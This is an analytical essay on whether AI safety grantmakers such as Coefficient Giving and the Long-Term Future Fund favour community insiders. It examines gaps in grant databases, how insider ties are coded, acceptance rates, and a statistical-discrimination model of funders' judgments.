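Anyone classifying the recipients first needs to know which ones are missing from the data. On November 1, 2026, Coefficient's two fund pages showed 88 grants for 2026, worth $286.9 million. Manifund identified three more grants, worth at least $240 million in total, that Coefficient had announced but that did not appear in its database: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood and $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. Someone who relied on the database alone would have missed almost half of the combined total.

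Coefficient normally publishes grants within a few months, so delay may explain all three gaps. But without such large grants, the database is still a poor basis for studying 2026. An analyst using it in November would have concluded that recipients were smaller and more numerous, relative to the total, than they were. The problem is milder for 2025, but the page for the whole AI fund still shows less than Coefficient says it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone.

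Coefficient also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep Coefficient's AI policy funding free of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. A list of grants may therefore show a gift to a malaria charity when the cash went to an AI company. Anyone testing the charge will need to know whether that company's founders are insiders.

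Smaller funders' records are also incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants, but its payout chart shows 823, and nobody outside the fund knows who received the other 123. A counter can still calculate the lowest and highest share that could have gone to insiders. For example, if 60 percent of the listed grants went to insiders, they received at least 420 grants. Their share of all 823 would be 51 percent if the missing grants all went to outsiders, and 66 percent if they all went to insiders. Insiders would have received a majority of the grants either way, but it could be a narrow one.

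That method fails when most of the record is missing. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million in total, but it itemizes only 9 percent of that. The total doesn't show who received the rest, so the insider share could be nearly anything.

### How concentrated the recipients are

The funder index is not evidence for or against claim 1, which is about recipients. Coefficient's largest announced AI grants include three, to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, that total at least $298 million. If all three fall within the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026, these organizations will have received about 30 percent of it.

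These figures put rough limits on the concentration index for recipients. If the remaining $702 million went to a very large number of small recipients, the index would be about 0.035, equivalent to 28 equal recipients. The upper limit is based on Resolution's grant, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made. If four more organizations had each received as much and one other had received the rest, the index would be only 0.14, equivalent to about seven equal recipients. An organization that won several grants could push the index higher, but recipients of Coefficient's money are almost certainly much less concentrated than the field's funders.

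So the announced grants don't support the claim that a handful of recipients get most of the money. The money was spread even more evenly in 2025. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received $28.7 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026). Good Ventures lists $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot. Together the two grants made up about 13 percent of Coefficient's total for the year. But Claim 1 is becoming more plausible, because 2026 is when Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million.

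Organizations that receive this money pass some of it on to others. BlueDot, which received $25.6 million, makes grants of its own and has paid more than a thousand recipients. A research group spends most of its grant on salaries and computing. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* advertises jobs for theorists, engineers and operations staff. Whether Resolution's money ends up with insiders depends partly on whom it hires over the next few years, and coding the organization at the time of the grant can't capture those hires.

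A recipient's list of funders can also make the field's funding look more varied than it is. In January 2026 *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* named five principal supporters, among them Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and described them as a diverse group. Coefficient's grant was $28.7 million. If the total was close to $30 million, the other funders supplied only a few percent of it. Their approval may still be useful as a second opinion, but FAR.AI could hardly have operated at the same size on their money.

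### Coding eight large grants

The table below applies the rule to eight of Coefficient's AI grants from 2025 and 2026 whose amounts are known. The 20 largest grants from those years would be the obvious sample for testing claim 2, but the public database can't be used to rank them because it omits the largest one. Seven of the eight grants in the table are worth $10 million or more. The eighth, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is smaller but shows how hard universities are to code.

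| Recipient | Amount ($ millions) | Narrow | Wide | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | No | Yes | Merged with a group that began on community regrants |
| Redwood Research | over 70 | Yes | Yes | A founder had worked at MIRI |
| Epoch AI | 68 | Unclear | Yes | Early money came through AI Safety Support |
| FAR.AI | 28.7 | Yes | Yes | Its founder had helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund |
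| BlueDot Impact | 25.6 | Yes | Yes | Grew out of the EA group in Cambridge, England |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 11.5 | Unclear | Yes | Began as a team at Rethink Priorities |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | 10 | No | No | Founder is a mathematician with no known earlier tie |
| MIT, AI trends research | 3.6 | No | Unclear | Depends on who works in the lab |

Under the narrow rule, definite insiders received about $124 million of the $377 million, or 33 percent. Adding the two unclear cases raises that to 54 percent. Under the wide rule, the share is 96 or 97 percent. By number, three to five of the eight grants went to insiders under the narrow rule, and six or seven under the wide rule.

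The result depends heavily on how a coder classifies Resolution. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's institute, none of which is on the narrow list. But Resolution merged with Timaeus, a research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people, most of them Manifund regrantors, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). If the coder decides that the merger makes Timaeus's history part of Resolution's, the wide rule applies. If the coder also treats Irving's long involvement in alignment research as community membership, the narrow share rises from 33 to 75 percent.

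Epoch is hard to classify for a different reason. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $42,000 to AI Safety Support so that Jaime Sevilla could expand a group studying trends in machine learning, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning*. Sevilla went on to lead Epoch. Receiving money through a charity is a connection to it, but it isn't the same as working there. The two coders might well disagree, and they should tell readers if they do, because $68 million depends on how Epoch is classified.

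It can be unclear who counts as a think tank's founder. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million over two years for an organization that works on AI standards, computing power and international agreements. It started inside Rethink Priorities, so it has an EA origin even if later staff come from government or law. Other think tanks began outside EA. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $1.6 million for SeedAI, a Washington group whose founder had worked in Congress and for the chipmaker Nvidia. Treating all policy organizations as the movement's lobbying arm would misclassify SeedAI.

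University grants are harder still to classify because the recipient on paper is the university. Open Philanthropy recorded $3.6 million for research on AI trends and their effects at MIT. MIT isn't a community-affiliated organization under any sensible rule, so a counter who codes legal recipients will treat every professor's grant as money to an outsider. Coding the laboratory is more informative but takes longer. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook and was eminent long before the movement existed, founded the AI safety center at Berkeley. Andrew Critch, who works there part-time, came from MIRI. The center would count as an outsider under a rule based on its head, but might not under one based on its staff. It is probably best to code a university grant by the person who leads the funded project, and to report university grants on their own line.

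The percentages from these eight grants shouldn't be applied to Coefficient's other grants, because the eight are not a random sample. Several are in the table because Coefficient chose to mention them in a post about its growing ambitions. Large general-support grants also tend to go to organizations that have existed for years, which favors those the community started when few others were interested in AI safety. A fair estimate for the whole portfolio would need a random sample of the 232 grants recorded for 2025, coded by people with no stake in the answer.

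Still, the table makes the wide version of claim 2 plausible for the biggest grants. Only Tsimerman's institute is clearly outside the community under both rules, and it received less than 3 percent of the money. The narrow version remains open. Many of the top organizations in the field share origins with the movement, but we can't tell from the table whether funders preferred them or hardly anyone else had built an organization ready to spend $70 million.

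### An earlier count by geography

The closest thing to a worked example covers grants for building the EA community, not for AI safety. In 2019 an anonymous effective altruist who had failed to win such funding examined three grant programs run by or connected with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and found that just over half of the money had gone to people or projects with ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London. About 85 percent had gone to Europe.

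The strongest part of that count concerned paid staff for local groups, a program worth about $1.4 million. European groups received 89.5 percent of the funded staff time, though they made up 43 percent of the groups in the movement's directory. The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that another survey put Europe's share of groups at 53 percent, and that the Oxford and London groups had been especially successful at sending members into careers the movement considered important. Even at 53 percent, Europe received far more staff time than its share of groups would predict. But if the Centre was right about performance, funding groups by their results would also distribute the money unevenly across regions.

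The count also shows how a coding rule can exaggerate a pattern. The critic assigned grants to Oxford, Cambridge or London if the recipient had ever had strong ties there, so an $80,000 grant for an Oxford graduate to work at Harvard counted as British. But the comparison figures for the movement's membership came from a survey of where people currently lived. A person who had studied at Oxford and moved to Boston would count as British among grantees but American among members. Some of the difference between the two groups would therefore appear even if grantmakers chose recipients at random. Any count of AI safety insiders that compares recipients with the whole field has to apply the same rule to both.

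The critic also ran into missing records. One of the programs, EA Grants, held a public round in 2017 that attracted 722 applicants and gave out about $480,000. Of the money for community projects, 56 percent went to rationality projects in the Bay Area and 27 percent to philosophy connected with Oxford. The program then held a second round, open only by referral, that gave out about $850,000. By 2019 the organizers had named only a few of the second round's recipients, so outsiders could not examine it as closely as the public round, even though it relied more on personal networks.

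None of this bears directly on claim 2, because almost everyone who applies for money to run an EA group is an insider by any definition. But it does show that ties can matter among insiders as well as between insiders and outsiders. A narrow count of AI safety grants could show that 90 percent went to insiders without revealing an imbalance between, say, a Berkeley researcher whom grantmakers see every week and an equally committed effective altruist in Nairobi.

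### Using co-authorship instead of a list

Someone who distrusts any list of core organizations could look at who writes papers with whom. In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line joins two researchers who have published together. A computer can search this network for clusters whose members publish together much more often than chance would predict. They would then calculate what share of grants went to each cluster, and only afterward look at what its members have in common.

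Modularity is the usual measure of how separate the clusters are. In an invented network with 1,000 lines, cluster A has 600 lines among its own members, cluster B has 300, and 100 lines cross between them, so 90 percent stay inside a cluster. Each line has two ends, so A has 1,300 of the 2,000 ends (65 percent) and B has 700 (35 percent). If the ends joined up at random, about 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5 percent, of the lines would stay inside a cluster. Modularity is the difference between the two figures, 0.90 − 0.545 = 0.355. A value near zero would mean that lines stay inside the supposed clusters about as often as they would at random.

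Separate clusters of co-authors would not by themselves show a social clique, since people who study the same problem naturally write together. Specialists in AI interpretability, who try to work out what happens inside a model, might form a cluster with no ties to effective altruism. Anyone counting would have to compare researchers working on the same topic and use only papers from before the grant, because funders often pay people to collaborate. Co-authorship also misses many recipients, since BlueDot trains people and much policy work never becomes an academic paper. It could therefore test the coding of research grants but could not replace coding for the whole field.

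## Comparing winners with everyone who applied

If a careful count found that 80 percent of AI safety grants went to insiders, that would settle claim 2 for those grants, but not claim 3, that insiders win over equally good outsiders. Insiders founded the field, so they may also make up most of the people qualified to work in it. If 80 percent of the good applicants were insiders, a funder that chose among good applicants at random would give insiders about 80 percent of its grants. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, because insiders' share of the grants is hard to interpret without knowing their share of the good applicants.

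Even well-informed testimony can have this problem. In the comments on Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), a former manager of the fund said they had not returned partly because they distrusted a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles". The manager had seen the applications, so the comment is good evidence of where the money went, but not of whether people outside those circles had sent in better proposals.

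### An invented round with 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical fund receives 200 applications from insiders and 800 from outsiders. It funds 60 insiders and 40 outsiders, so the acceptance rates are 30 percent and 5 percent. An insider who applies is six times as likely to get a grant as an outsider who applies.

The fund then asks reviewers to rate every proposal without knowing who wrote it.

| Blind reviewers' rating | Insiders funded | Outsiders funded |
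|---|---|---|
| Strong | 52 of 80 (65%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Not strong | 8 of 120 (7%) | 16 of 740 (2%) |
| All proposals | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

Among strong proposals, an insider's is only 1.6 times as likely to win as an outsider's. The overall gap was sixfold mainly because 40 percent of insiders' proposals were strong, compared with 7.5 percent of outsiders'.

The remaining gap still matters. Insiders won 60 of the 100 grants. If the fund had ignored who knew whom, but had made the same number of grants to strong proposals and the same number to the rest, insiders would have won about 47, and about 13 more grants would have gone to outsiders. Insiders would still have won nearly half the grants, though they were a fifth of the applicants.

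Luck probably doesn't explain the gap in a round this large. If ties made no difference, a gap of 25 percentage points or more among the strong proposals would appear about once in 300 rounds. But a fund a tenth of the size would have only 14 strong proposals to compare, so the same gap could easily arise by chance.

Favoritism could explain the difference between 65 and 40 percent, but so could differences in proposal quality or in what the fund knew about applicants. "Strong" is a broad category, and the insiders' proposals might be concentrated near the top of it. The fund may also have known who had finished their previous projects, which blind reviewers could not see. Knowing more about some applicants than others can create a gap like this by itself, even if the fund would treat two equally well-known applicants the same.

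The true gap could also be larger than it looks, because reviewers who can't see names may still overrate proposals that resemble their own thinking. If they do, outsiders rated "strong" would be better, on average, than insiders with the same rating, and the fund would still have rejected more of them.

### People who never apply

An acceptance rate covers only people who applied. To apply, a researcher has to hear about the fund in time, expect a fair hearing and, often, have someone to name as a referee. If another 60 outsiders could have sent the invented fund strong proposals but had never heard of it, only 24 of 120 strong outsiders, or 20 percent, would have received money, though the fund's records would still show 40 percent.

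If outsiders expect to lose, perhaps only the best of them will apply, which raises outsiders' acceptance rate and can make the fund look fair. A fund that advertises widely may look worse because it attracts many irrelevant proposals from outsiders.

A forum exchange in 2019 shows how a pool of applicants can form. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) had announced 13 grants worth $439,197 from a round open for about a month. A reader noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers the fund had supported in two recent rounds had little or no online presence. The reader would have funded people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and named five.

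One of the fund's managers replied that they were also most excited about people who took part in online discussion, but that few of them had applied. Alex Zhu, another manager, had instead found some grantees through networking. The first manager acknowledged that networking selects for slightly different things, but thought the results were pretty good given how few active online researchers had applied.

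A fund can't choose people who don't apply, so the reply is a fair defense of the fund's decisions but a weaker defense of how it found applicants, because a manager who networks mostly meets people connected to their own acquaintances. Three of Zhu's four write-ups in that round disclosed a friendship or shared housing with the grantee. That doesn't show that a better applicant was rejected, or that those three grantees came through networking.

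One of the five people on the reader's list then said they had applied once, without much effort, and the fund had turned them down. They were about to apply seriously, but still had no referees because they knew few people in the research community. Another participant thought the people one met at private research retreats, or on visits to places like MIRI, were better on average than people who posted on LessWrong. The reader who had started the discussion answered that such settings were hard to get into without an invitation, and that some workshops cost too much to be worth the trip.

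Regular writers on LessWrong already have ties to the rationalist community. Evan Hubinger, another of the five, later became a manager of the fund. If people that close to the community had trouble finding a referee, a computer scientist who had never heard of LessWrong would probably have found it harder.

The fund later made applying easier. After Bergal became its chair in February 2021, it replaced three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time. Bergal believed this had brought in good projects that other funders never saw. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, according to *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, 2023).

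In 2022 the much richer FTX Future Fund (2022), which belonged to the charitable foundation of Bankman-Fried's exchange, tried to reach outsiders directly. It publicized an open call on Twitter with a simple form and a long list of project ideas, hoping to attract people such as technology founders who had read about existential risk but had never worked on it. The fund received more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. Most of those that interested the staff came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas.

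This result supports the defenders' view that insiders make up most of the qualified applicants. But the staff who decided which applications were interesting knew the community well. A commenter also doubted that someone with a full-time job and no EA contacts could come up with a fundable project in three weeks. Another, who had ties to the movement and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, weeks after the deadline. Through the call, the fund did find some people it might otherwise have missed, including Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician who received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators.

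Interest outside the community has probably grown since then. The first round of the British government's alignment program drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI. Some of those applicants surely had ties to EA, but the community has far fewer than 466 organizations. A defender can no longer assume that hardly anyone else wants to do this work, though there may still be few others who do it well.

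### The acceptance rates funders publish

Several funders report how many applications they received and how many they funded. The table also includes figures from *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). A blog popular with rationalists runs this grants program, which funds many things besides AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

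| Fund and period | Applications | Funded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 open call | over 1,700 | 69 | 4% |
| UK AISI, first alignment round | over 800 | 60 | about 7% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |

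None of these funders breaks down its figures by applicants' ties, so nobody can make even the crude comparison of 30 percent with 5 percent for a real fund.

A split would also be easy to misread because the acceptance rate depends on what counts as an application. Leaving out proposals that staff rejected at a glance raises the Long-Term Future Fund's most recent rate from 19.3 to 23.7 percent. For January 2022 to April 2023, it raises the rate from 37.4 to 50 percent, according to *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). If strangers send most of the irrelevant proposals, leaving these out makes the comparison fairer. But if staff dismiss unfamiliar ideas too quickly, it hides the decisions a critic would want to examine.

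The fund's figures are also hard to reconcile. Bergal's monthly averages imply roughly 1,190 applications for those 16 months, so the 327 grants the fund paid would be 28 percent of applications instead of 37. Withdrawn applications might account for some of the difference. An error of that size wouldn't matter much if insiders were six times as likely to win, but it could obscure a gap of a few percentage points.

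Acceptance rates also rise and fall with the money available. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when funding for the field shrank, and Bergal estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the fund's grants from earlier that year. If insiders heard about the fund first and applied while money was plentiful, they would have a higher acceptance rate than outsiders who applied a year later, even if the managers treated everyone alike. Comparisons should therefore be limited to people who applied within the same few months.

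The FTX Future Fund came closest to publishing what the invented example requires. Its initial reviewers gave about 20 percent of applications at least 6 out of 10, meaning they deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund financed only 18 percent of those. Staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases, where a friend's recommendation could matter most. With a record of applicants' ties, the fund could have compared insiders and outsiders who had the same score. But ties could also have affected the scores, since the fund didn't say that it hid names from the reviewers.

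Funders awarded much of the money outside open calls, so there are no rejected applicants to study. The FTX Future Fund had committed $132 million by June 2022. Its open call accounted for about a fifth of that money and for 15 of the fund's 76 AI grants. More than half the money went to 25 projects that staff found themselves. Coefficient's shift toward headhunting also leaves fewer rejected applicants to compare with the winners.

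Other funders screen applicants before the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who first win a smaller "speculation grant", and over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. An acceptance rate for the main round would therefore leave out most of the people who failed to get a speculation grant. *Lightcone Commons*, the announcement of a new funding program that uses the same evaluation method, proposes to drop this requirement.

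Ties to a funder can also prevent an applicant from getting a grant. Astral Codex Ten turned down some good ideas partly because of complicated conflicts of interest. If careful funders often do this, insiders' acceptance rate will understate the quality of their proposals.

More data may come soon. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, that will include breakdowns by cause area and grant size. The announced list does not include applicants' ties.

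### Three stronger tests

**Blind re-review** means taking old applications, removing names, employers and referees, and asking new reviewers to score them. If the fund accepted insiders more often than outsiders with the same score, it should explain why. But a person's record is often the best evidence in the application, and a specialist may recognize the applicant from the project alone. One partial solution is to describe the record without identifying the person. The Long-Term Future Fund did something similar when it published disguised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. A reviewer could judge one of these, for example, without knowing the applicant's connections: the applicant had "published research on neural network optimization" in major venues and wanted $6,000 for weekend work on making language models easier to interpret.

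**Following up applicants near the cut-off** means comparing what everyone just above and just below it had achieved a few years later, since their proposals are usually about equally good. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and a commenter suggested it to the FTX Future Fund in 2022. If outsiders who narrowly missed out did as well without a grant as insiders who narrowly got one, the fund had probably asked too much of outsiders.

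The Long-Term Future Fund created a natural version of this test when it raised its bar. Some people won grants in early 2022 with scores that would have been too low a year later. They could be compared with people who had the same scores but applied after the change. The first group may include dozens of grants. The comparison would require managers to have scored consistently, which Bergal also assumed when estimating the effect of the new bar.

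Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leaned toward projects that one manager was very excited about and the others were more neutral on, rather than simply financing the proposals with the highest average scores. The theory was that strong individual enthusiasm is better than consensus at finding the rare big success. One grant, of $99,330, went to a group that maintains websites for people entering AI safety, although two of the managers who had studied it closely doubted that it met the bar. Because a champion matters more than a good average under this rule, anyone using the cut-off test would have to record who championed each project and whether that manager already knew the applicant.

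**Comparing the later success of insider and outsider grantees** looks simplest, because it requires no information about rejected applicants. If a fund holds outsiders to a higher standard, the outsiders it funds should do better than the insiders. But averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose 30 of the invented fund's 60 insiders had an 80 percent chance of success, the other 30 had a 20 percent chance, and all 40 outsiders had a 40 percent chance.

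| Funded group | Expected successes | Average success | Weakest grantee's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 insiders | 30 | 50% | 20% |
| 40 outsiders | 16 | 40% | 40% |

The fund set a higher bar for outsiders. It accepted insiders with a 20 percent chance of success but no outsider with less than a 40 percent chance. The insiders it funded still did better on average, which makes the fund look generous to outsiders. If it turned down outsiders with a 35 percent chance, funding ten of them instead of ten insiders with a 20 percent chance would have produced 1.5 more successes on average. Only the marginal grants, those the fund almost didn't make, show the bar for each group, because the strongest applicants would have won grants under any rule.

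Hits-based giving makes averages even less reliable. If one grant in 50 produces most of the value, whichever group happens to include that grantee will look better. A comparison of marginal grants would have to cover many rounds for such luck to even out.

### What became of earlier grantees

The best-known review of the Long-Term Future Fund's results is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). At least two years after grantees from two rounds got their money, Nuño Sempere searched the web, LessWrong and the EA Forum for evidence of what they had done.

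| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The success rate would be 48 percent if every project with little information had failed, and 74 percent if they had all succeeded. Sempere at first took a grantee's lack of online traces as a sign of failure, but followed up and found that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

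One clear success was the $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere noted that the higher view counts didn't show whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

Sempere also found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. That supports choosing people by their record, which outsiders can also have, more than it supports choosing people because a manager likes them. But if funders expect people to prove themselves unpaid first, they favor those with savings or an employer who allows side projects.

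The review can't test claim 3 because it covers only winners and doesn't separate insiders from outsiders. It also shows how hard it is to find an independent judge. Sempere left out grants to five more of the 28 grantees because of a perceived conflict of interest. The grant-by-grant assessments stayed private to spare people embarrassment, so readers can't check the ratings.

Later discussions of single grants are less useful. One reviewer of the fund's record questioned a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. In the comments on *Review of past grants*, someone from Lightcone Infrastructure replied that most software startups produce nothing and that the sum would pay for only two to five months of engineering at market rates. Under hits-based giving, neither one failed game nor one popular video channel is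 evidence about favoritism.

The fund's results are also weak evidence about its successor. *Closing the LTFF* attributes the old fund's record mostly to the judgment of particular people, who have now left. According to its donor page, *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can evaluated the old fund in 2023 and relied on it for recommendations, but doesn't extend that conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund. It expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, when there are some grants to examine. If that evaluation included a sample of rejected applicants, it could begin to test claim 3.

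## When personal trust is good evidence and when it misleads

Defenders of AI safety funders say that funders who draw on personal knowledge of an applicant are using ordinary good judgment. Whether the defenders are right depends on how reliable that knowledge is and on what happens to applicants nobody at the funder knows.

### The case for backing people you know

In a young field, funders have little besides personal trust to go on. Someone with a new idea for AI alignment in 2016 had few papers to show, and it could take years to find out whether the idea was any good. Hardly anyone was qualified to review it, and many of the qualified people had their own projects to fund. A proposal describes an applicant's plans but doesn't show whether they will admit when a plan has failed, keep working through a discouraging year or tell a funder bad news. Former colleagues and housemates have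 often seen how the applicant behaves in such situations, and honesty and persistence are hard to fake for years.

Holden Karnofsky defended this kind of trust in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy about hits-based giving, or accepting that most grants will fail in the hope that a few succeed enough to make up for the rest. He considered a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as promising as one certain to prevent 500, since each prevents 500 deaths on average, and he was open to work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail. His examples of past hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

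Opportunities like these rarely come with strong evidence or expert agreement. If they did, somebody else would probably have funded them already. Karnofsky therefore wanted a few well-informed people to make the decisions, relying on close, trusting relationships with those who knew a field best. He didn't expect them to be able to justify every grant to outsiders.

The people who knew a field best were often friends of the funder's staff. Karnofsky lived in a house with others interested in effective altruism, and wrote that a rule keeping friends out of the funder's decisions would exclude some of the advisers he valued most. He admitted that such ties greatly raised the risk of poor judgment. To limit that risk, staff would disclose their ties to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, learn the main issues themselves, ask how their relationships might be distorting their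 views, and consult colleagues without such ties. If a grant still appealed to many friends and hardly anyone else after these checks, he thought avoiding it could mean missing one of the best chances to do good.

This is a strong argument against ignoring what friends know. But it covers only the hits a funder would lose by excluding friends. A funder also loses a hit whenever it turns down a brilliant stranger, and nobody there is likely to notice.

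### One fund's reasons in 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 in April 2019 and explained its decisions in unusual detail. Its final record, *April 2019* (2019), lists 21 grantees and $875,150 in grants.

Some of the ties were very close. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for independent research by a co-founder of Zhu's earlier software company, who had managed a team of six engineers there for two years. Oliver Habryka recommended $20,000 for a housemate, though he was more hesitant about this grant than about most of the others. He said he was its main supporter and had seen no evidence of the housemate's judgment that an outsider could check. He recommended it because he and others saw potential, and because a researcher whose work excited him wanted to collaborate with the housemate. Zhu probably had better evidence, because running a company with someone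 shows how they work, whereas sharing a house may show more about their character than about their research.

Habryka also gave a general reason for preferring people the community already knew when he explained a $30,000 grant to a researcher between jobs. He borrowed advice for startups that moving a person who has "already demonstrated trust and skills" is easier than starting with a stranger. He thought an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. He had read only a little of the researcher's work, and his opinion of it was not why he recommended the grant.

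Applicants didn't have to know a manager, though. Habryka had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote about. He recommended $28,000 to give copies of a rationalist Harry Potter novel to mathematics olympiad contestants because two teams with experience of similar projects were involved. He didn't know the organizer and had no strong endorsement. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, won $30,000 partly by working through textbooks and posting ideas on LessWrong, where anyone could see how he reasoned. Habryka doubted that Turner's line of research would do much for the central problems of alignment, but he deferred to other researchers he trusted, who were more excited about it.

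Strangers with shorter track records had a harder time. The fund received almost 100 applications. When a reader asked why it had rejected promising ones, Habryka answered that some plans seemed good but that he couldn't assess the applicant without spending time he didn't have. He thought this probably explained why so many grantees had dealt with the managers before. If so, good plans from unknown people were rejected because assessing those people would have taken too long, which can happen even if no manager prefers friends.

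### A model with no favoritism

Economists developed a model of this situation to study hiring. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, considered employers who can't observe a worker's ability and rely on a test score and the worker's race or sex. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, described a version where two groups are equally able, the test is less reliable for one of them, and the employer hires only people above a cutoff. In their extreme example, the test measures one group's ability perfectly and doesn't measure the other's at all, so the employer hires half of the first group and nobody from the second.

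The same model works for grants. Suppose research quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, both among people a funder knows and among strangers. The funder wants to support anyone whose quality exceeds 1, which is about 16 percent of each group. It sees only a signal equal to quality plus random error. The error has a variance of 0.25 for people the funder knows and 4 for strangers.

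A sensible funder doesn't take a very high signal at face value, because part of it is probably luck. It moves each signal toward the average, and moves noisier signals further:

expected quality = signal × 1 / (1 + noise variance)

The funder therefore multiplies an acquaintance's signal by 0.8 and a stranger's by 0.2. An acquaintance needs a signal of at least 1.25 to reach an expected quality of 1, and about 13 percent of acquaintances have one that high. A stranger needs a signal of at least 5, and about 1.3 percent of strangers have one.

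Acquaintances are ten times as likely as strangers to get a grant, even though the two groups are equally good and the funder requires the same expected quality from everyone. Claim 3, that insiders win over equally good outsiders, can therefore be true without favoritism. If 200 acquaintances and 800 strangers apply, about 26 acquaintances and 10 strangers get grants, although about 32 acquaintances and 127 strangers are good enough.

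The gap widens when money is short. If the funder raises its bar to 1.5, about 4.7 percent of acquaintances still pass but only 0.04 percent of strangers do, so an acquaintance is more than 100 times as likely to pass. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe a related result by the economists Cornell and Welch. As more candidates compete for a fixed number of places, the group that employers can judge better becomes almost certain to take every place.

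### Telling good information from bias

Now suppose that friendship adds 0.5 to every friend's signal and the funder doesn't correct for it. A friend whose signal should be 0.75 appears to have a signal of 1.25 and gets a grant. The share of friends who get grants rises to about 25 percent. The weakest friend funded has an expected quality of only 0.6, while a stranger still needs an expected quality of 1.

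The funder could instead keep its judgment of friends unbiased and learn more about strangers, perhaps through longer interviews or a short paid trial. If that cuts the noise in its judgment of strangers from 4 to 1, about 8 percent of them pass.

| Case | Share who pass | Share of good applicants who pass | Average quality of grantees | Expected quality at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances | 13% | 64% | 1.45 | 1.0 |
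| Strangers | 1.3% | 5% | 1.16 | 1.0 |
| Acquaintances, with a bias of 0.5 | 25% | 89% | 1.13 | 0.6 |
| Strangers, with better review | 8% | 33% | 1.32 | 1.0 |

Average success is a poor guide here, as it was in the invented round of 1,000 applications. With the bias, friends and strangers do about equally well, so a biased funder looks fair.

Decisions about weaker applicants are better evidence of whether a funder is biased. In the unbiased model, an acquaintance of average quality has a 0.6 percent chance of a grant, the same as an average stranger. Being well known to the funder greatly helps strong applicants but not mediocre ones. If the model includes a bias toward acquaintances, an average acquaintance's chance rises to 6.7 percent. So if a funder accepted many more proposals from acquaintances than from strangers among those rated mediocre by reviewers who don't know the applicants,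 better information is unlikely to be the reason.

Reducing noise can help more than removing bias. We can compare them by adding up how far each grantee's expected quality is above the bar, subtracting any shortfalls. With 200 acquaintances and 800 strangers, ending the bias raises the total by about 5, while reviewing strangers better raises it by about 18. This leaves out the cost of the extra review and requires that the funder can afford about 53 more grants. Still, it suggests that a funder could stop favoring its friends and miss most of the possible gain.

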